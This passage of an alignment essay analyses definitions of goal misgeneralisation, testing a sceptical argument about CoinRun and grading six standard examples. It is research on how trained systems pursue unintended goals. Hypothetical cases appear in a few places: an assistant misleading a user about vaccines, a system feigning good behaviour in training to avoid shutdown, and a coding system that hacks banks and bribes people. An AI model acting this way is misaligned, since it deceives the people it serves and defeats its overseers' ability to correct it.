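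## What a definition must require

Suppose an observer tests a CoinRun agent on many new levels and finds that "move right" predicts what it does on all of them. A sceptic can accept this finding and still deny that the agent has a wrong goal. The argument runs as follows:

1. The training data fitted two goals, fetching the coin and going to the right-hand end.
2. Nothing in training favoured the coin.
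3. An agent makes an error only if it goes against something in its training.
4. The agent therefore made no error, and its goal is not wrong.

The claim about what counts as an error is easy to leave unsaid, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

Parts of this argument come from people who do not accept its conclusion. *Alignment Can Improve Generalisation*, a forum post by Armstrong and colleagues, describes "go to the right" and "get the coin" as "fully equivalent" in the agent's reward data. Yet they present the same experiment, which used their method ACE to ask a human to choose between two candidate rewards, as a solution to goal misgeneralisation. Similarly, jbkjr and Langosco write in their post on the original experiments that the training reward had no straightforward generalisation in the maze with a choice of colour or shape, so the agent's inductive biases decided the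 outcome. In a comment on that post, Rohin Shah defended CoinRun as an especially clear case of an agent with robust capabilities and an objective that was not robust.

### Testing the sceptical argument

The training data fit both goals in standard CoinRun and in the maze with the cheese always in the corner. Langosco and colleagues concede this and say that goal misgeneralisation is unavoidable in these two environments if the training method's inductive biases do not match what the designers want. But Monster Gridworld and the mazes with rare distinguishing levels included rewards that counted against the proxy, so the argument covers at best some of the standard examples.

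Whether anything in training favoured the coin depends on what "training" includes. CoinRun's reward function favours the coin wherever it lies, which is why *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* calls the goal correctly specified. But the rewards the agent actually received favoured neither goal, so the sceptic is right about those. Training also includes the choice of network and learning method, and these happened to favour the wrong goal.

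The weakest step is the claim about error. A learner can reason badly from its evidence, or it can reason well and still do the wrong thing by some standard. The assistant that books Alice's flights had seen two choices that fit both her real preferences and a liking for expensive night flights. We can hardly say it misread the evidence, but it still booked a flight she did not want. A goal is "wrong" in this second sense when it differs from the one the designers intended, and the designers of CoinRun intended the agent to fetch the coin.

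Shah and colleagues explain goal misgeneralisation partly by this ambiguity. They write that the feedback is correct but underspecified, meaning that several goals fit it. On their account, the sceptic who points to the ambiguity has found the cause of the failure, but it is still a failure. They also accept that their account shows only that training could produce either the intended goal or another one, and cannot predict which.

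The sceptic's premises do limit what we can learn from CoinRun. The experiment is evidence of a strong inductive bias. It is not evidence that agents disregard the rewards they receive, because running right never conflicted with the reward during training. A person watching the same levels would probably guess that the coin matters, but only because people are already familiar with coins.

### Whether the designers are to blame

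A sceptic could instead blame the designers. If they provided training levels that fit more than one goal, they failed to communicate what they wanted, and goal misgeneralisation would just be another name for a faulty specification.

Part of the disagreement is about what the word *underspecified* applies to. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says that a goal is often misspecified because it is *under-specified*, and attributes goal misgeneralisation to a limited amount of training data. Shah and colleagues apply the word to the feedback in goal misgeneralisation. A statement of a goal is underspecified if it has several reasonable interpretations, like an instruction to "behave ethically". Training data are underspecified if several goals fit them, even when the goal is stated precisely in code.

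This difference affects how the designers can fix a failure. They could change CoinRun's reward function to subtract 100 points for reaching the end without the coin. But if the coin is always at the end, this penalty never applies, and training with the same random seed would produce an identical network. To change the result, they would have to change the levels, the network or the training method. It is fair to hold the designers responsible for their choice of levels, but that does not mean the reward function is at fault.

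The consequences also don't depend on who is to blame. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that rates those results. If the ratings are systematically biased, better predictions can make the outcome worse, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal. Engineers who mistook the problem for a capability failure might improve the predictions and increase the harm, whether or not the training data was ambiguous.

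### Three definitions compared

All three published definitions require the system to do badly on the intended goal while pursuing another one, but their other requirements differ.

| | Langosco and colleagues | Shah and colleagues | Friedl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance in training | High reward, by assumption | Good, with correct feedback | Exactly optimal |
| Performance in the new setting | Low reward | Behaviour does not fit the intended goal | Very suboptimal |
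| Evidence of another goal | Goals explain the behaviour better than simple rules | Behaviour fits some other goal | Behaviour is optimal for some other utility |
| Must be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting | No | Yes | No |
| Training data must separate the goals | No | No | No |

The condition about ability can change whether a failure counts as goal misgeneralisation. A CoinRun agent might never have learned to move left, and might need almost as much training to learn it as a new network would. If the coin is to the left of the starting point, this agent runs to the right-hand end and gets no reward. Langosco and colleagues would count this as goal misgeneralisation if a goal explains the agent's path better than a rule does. Friedl and colleagues' definition would also include it if the agent had played perfectly in training. Shah and colleagues would classify it as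 a capability failure.

None of the definitions requires the training data to be enough to determine which goal was right. The papers discuss ambiguity when they explain what causes goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues, for example, list as a precondition that some proxy correlates with the intended goal in training and stops correlating with it afterwards. A sceptic who objects that the CoinRun data were ambiguous has therefore not found anything these definitions overlooked.

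### Why "some other goal" is not enough

The requirement that an agent pursue some other goal excludes nothing unless the definition limits which goals count. Let π be the policy of any agent without memory, and write π(s) for the action it takes in situation s. For simplicity, assume that it always takes the same action in the same situation. Now define a reward by

R(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise.

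The agent earns 1 at every step, and no policy can do better, so it is optimal for this reward whatever it does.

Friedl and colleagues' definition places no limit on the other utility, so taken literally it also counts capability failures as goal misgeneralisation. Suppose an agent plays perfectly in training but gets stuck against the first crate in every new level. Its policy is very suboptimal for getting the coin and optimal for a utility that rewards pushing against crates, so it meets both conditions. Friedl and colleagues clearly meant to exclude such an agent, since they explain the second condition as a sign that the agent is still capable. To exclude it, the definition must limit which utilities are permitted.

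Allowing contrived goals also weakens the sceptic's argument. If the list of goals has no limit, then for every system that does perfectly in training and fails later, some other goal fits the training data. The sceptic's first premise is then true of all such systems, so it does not make CoinRun a special case.

Researchers already limit the permitted goals, though mostly informally. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* refers to a "high-level goal". Shah and colleagues chose only examples in which the system achieves a near-optimal score on some "non-trivial task", but they did not include this criterion in their definition or say what makes a task non-trivial. They also treat some differences between goals as unimportant. Their flight assistant gives cost a weight of 1 but would behave the same with a weight of 0.999, and they set the second goal aside as irrelevant.

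The same team applied a similar standard to an experiment that they dropped. Their forum post, *More Examples of Goal Misgeneralization*, describes the idea that a language model that summarises news articles might learn that stating facts about the world is important, and then invent facts when summarising an essay that contains none. When they tested this, the model did sometimes make up facts. But its behaviour was mostly strange, and the team didn't think it was competently pursuing the goal of stating facts. If they had counted every output that some goal could explain, they could have reported the experiment as an example of goal misgeneralisation.

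The formal definition by Langosco and colleagues copes better because it compares goals with rules. Suppose an observer takes each rule on the list of devices and adds the goal of following it to the list of goals, in the same proportions. Each added goal makes a path exactly as probable as the corresponding rule does. The additions can bring the two averages closer, but they cannot raise the average for goals above the average for rules if it started below. An observer can still change the result by adding a goal that suits a particular path after seeing it.

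Choosing the goal after seeing the behaviour is a problem even when every candidate goal is sensible. Imagine a maze agent that turns at random at 16 forks, and a researcher who then searches 500 unrelated goals for one that predicts its turns. Any one goal has only a 0.2% chance (137 ÷ 65,536) of predicting at least 14 of the 16 turns, but the chance that at least one of the 500 does so is about 65% (1 − 0.9979⁵⁰⁰). The match would be impressive if the researcher had named the goal in advance, but it means very little after a search of this size.

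### Four proposed requirements

The gaps in the published definitions suggest four requirements. They are a proposal, not an established standard, and only the one about ability is already part of a published definition:

1. **The specification answers the test case.** The reward function or scoring rule says what counts as success in the new setting, and what it says agrees with what the designers want.
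2. **The agent could achieve the intended goal there.** It has the necessary skills, or could acquire them with a little tuning.
3. **One alternative goal predicts its behaviour across varied tests.** Researchers choose this goal from a list that they fixed before the tests.
4. **Researchers report the grade of ambiguity.** They state whether the training data were strictly ambiguous between the two goals, contained rare distinguishing cases, or settled the matter.

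The requirement about the specification distinguishes learning the wrong goal from having to choose between goals when the designers never specified which was right. In CoinRun, the training data leave the goal ambiguous, but the reward function still applies when the coin is moved, so it settles which goal is right. In the maze where the agent chooses between colour and shape, the designers had not said which mattered.

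A specification can be a person's preferences rather than code. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually met her friends in restaurants. Its training fits both "book what Alice prefers" and "book a restaurant", and none of it involves a pandemic. When the pandemic comes, Alice asks for a video call, but the assistant keeps pushing for a restaurant and falsely tells her that vaccinated people cannot catch the disease. Nobody had written a rule for this case, but Alice's request settles what the assistant should do, because her preferences define the goal.

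Sometimes nobody can supply the answer afterwards, as with InstructGPT. *More Examples of Goal Misgeneralization* predicts that such cases will become harder to classify as systems grow more complicated, because it will be harder to analyse the feedback the systems received and to work out what feedback they would have received for doing something else.

Ability needs checking because a sceptic can present some examples as capability failures. A commenter on the same post objected that an agent with no means of learning about a sudden change in its environment will naturally fail. The objection is reasonable for the agent that follows a misleading partner, which would have to discover during the episode that the partner was wrong. It is much less convincing for Monster Gridworld. That agent sees the whole grid, so it can see that there are no monsters, and it already knows how to collect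 apples, so it has nothing new to learn.

The evidence about ability in CoinRun is indirect. Armstrong and colleagues' agent collected noticeably more moved coins after a little extra training on them. This resembles the tuning test that Shah and colleagues propose and suggests that the agent already had much of the skill. It still missed over a quarter of the coins, so it may have lacked some necessary skills, such as finding its way back to a coin it had passed.

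A single kind of test is usually not enough to identify the alternative goal. Shah and colleagues define goals relative to a setting, so they accept that a system's behaviour may reveal different goals in different settings. In CoinRun, only the test with a permeable wall distinguished "move right" from "reach the wall". Langosco and colleagues had both possibilities in mind when they ran this test, so it is better evidence than a description they thought of afterwards.

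The researchers' description of the Keys and Chests agent lacks such a test. They say it collects keys while "sometimes visiting chests". In a comment on the 2021 post by jbkjr and Langosco, Adam Shimi suggested the goal "collect all the keys and then open all the chests" instead. A third possibility is a mixed goal of one point per key and one per chest. Researchers could distinguish the last two by giving the agent a key and placing a chest one step away from its route to a distant second key. An agent with Shimi's goal should leave the chest until later, while one with the mixed goal and discounted rewards should usually open the chest first. "Sometimes visiting chests" fits either result, so it is hard to refute.

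A suitable list of goals for CoinRun might include touching each kind of object, reaching each part of the level and moving in each direction. It should also include simple combinations, such as moving right and taking any coin nearby, because the maze agents that Mini and colleagues studied behaved roughly this way. The list would leave out "do whatever this network does" and goals that mention the training levels. The drawback is that a network might have learned something that is not on the list. In that case, no listed goal would predict its behaviour well, and researchers should report that result rather than invent a goal to fit.

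### Whether the data must be sufficient

A sceptic might want to replace the requirement to report the ambiguity with a stricter condition. A failure would count as goal misgeneralisation only if the training data were enough to determine which goal was right. CoinRun and the corner maze would no longer qualify, but Monster Gridworld might, as might Cheese in the Corner with 1% distinguishing levels.

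Excluding strictly ambiguous cases would make "misgeneralisation" a more accurate name, since every remaining case would involve a system that failed to learn from evidence it had. It would also make experiments easier to interpret. If an agent pursues the proxy after training on strictly ambiguous levels, the result shows which goal its inductive bias favours. If it does so despite thousands of distinguishing levels, the result also shows how much evidence that bias can outweigh. Resolving strict ambiguity requires new situations or further information about the goal, whereas if distinguishing levels are present but rare, it may be enough to give them more weight in training, as minimax-regret methods do.

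However, whether the data are enough depends on the list of goals and on how much training one allows. In the game with cheese on a dish, longer training on the same mixture of levels gradually removed the failure.

More seriously, the condition would exclude the failures that worry researchers most. Shah and colleagues imagine two very capable systems, one that does what its designers want and another that has a different goal but acts in exactly the same way throughout training because it knows that its designers may shut it down if it misbehaves. No amount of behaviour in training could distinguish them. If the definition required sufficient data, the second system could deceive its designers and later cause a disaster without counting as a case of goal misgeneralisation.

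Shah and colleagues' more detailed story has the same structure. A programming system learns to get people to click the button that accepts its code. At first the best way to do this is to write useful code, but later the system hacks into banks and bribes people to click. They call the story speculative and do not expect events to unfold this way, but it shows why a purely ambiguous period of training can matter a great deal.

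Such gaps are also common, because training data always hold some features of the world fixed. Shah and colleagues give the absence of a major world war and the low price of clean water in rich countries as examples. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that failures of this type are not unlikely, because training and deployment inevitably differ. Saying that the data never covered a situation does not help the people affected by what the system does in it.

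These considerations favour a broad definition, with each case graded by how strongly the training rewards counted against the proxy. The claim that agents fail to learn from their rewards should rest only on cases where the rewards did count against it. Research on the risks of deploying trained systems can also use CoinRun, because the agent keeps its skills and does the wrong thing, whether or not its training rewards could have taught it the right one.

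### The standard examples

The table applies the four requirements to six examples. "Not tested" means the experiments in the literature above provide no direct evidence on that requirement.

| Example | Specification answers the test case | Agent could achieve the intended goal | One alternative goal predicts varied tests | Training data | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Yes | Probably | Yes, "move right" | Strictly ambiguous | Goal misgeneralisation |
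| Corner maze | Yes | Not tested | Only with the cheese moved | Strictly ambiguous | Probable goal misgeneralisation |
| Colour or shape | No, unless the designers choose one | Doubtful for some agents | No | Strictly ambiguous | Unanswered question |
| Keys and Chests | Yes | Mostly | Not tested against rivals | Nearly ambiguous | Probable, but the goal is unclear |
| Monster Gridworld | Yes | Yes | Only in longer episodes | Rare distinguishing cases | Partial goal misgeneralisation |
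| InstructGPT | Unknown | Not tested | Not tested | Unknown | Undecided |

CoinRun meets the requirements better than most of the other examples, although its training data were strictly ambiguous. It does not meet them perfectly, because the researchers never fixed a full list of goals and nobody has shown that the original agent recognises a coin away from the wall. If the direct test of recognition described earlier showed that it does not, CoinRun would count as a capability failure instead.

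The corner maze needs two fairly easy experiments. To test the agent's ability, researchers could train it briefly with the cheese in new places and compare its progress with that of a new network. They could also start the mouse in the upper right corner. An agent that seeks the corner should stay there, but one that follows some rule about moving up and right might, for instance, push against the wall, so the researchers would have to extend the maze beyond the old corner to tell the two apart.

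The choice between colour and shape fails other requirements besides the one about the specification. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that some agents probably could not detect the red line. If the designers had wanted lines, such an agent's failure to reach one would look more like a capability failure than goal misgeneralisation. Also, when the researchers offered some of the same agents a green line, "go to yellow things" no longer predicted their behaviour.

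Monster Gridworld is the only example in the table that clearly meets the stricter condition, if "enough" means that the rewards contained evidence against the proxy. Its agent's goal is less definite than the CoinRun agent's, because the agent's behaviour was between what the intended goal and the proxy would each produce. Researchers could test the proxy further by removing the monsters at the start of an episode, or by placing a shield and an apple at equal distances from the agent.

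InstructGPT has the most unknowns, and some may never be resolved. Experimenters could measure whether a little further training teaches the model to refuse harmful questions, or whether "be informative" predicts its answers across many kinds of request. But whether the example counts as goal misgeneralisation also depends on what the original raters would have said, and if they would have disagreed with each other, there may be no single answer.
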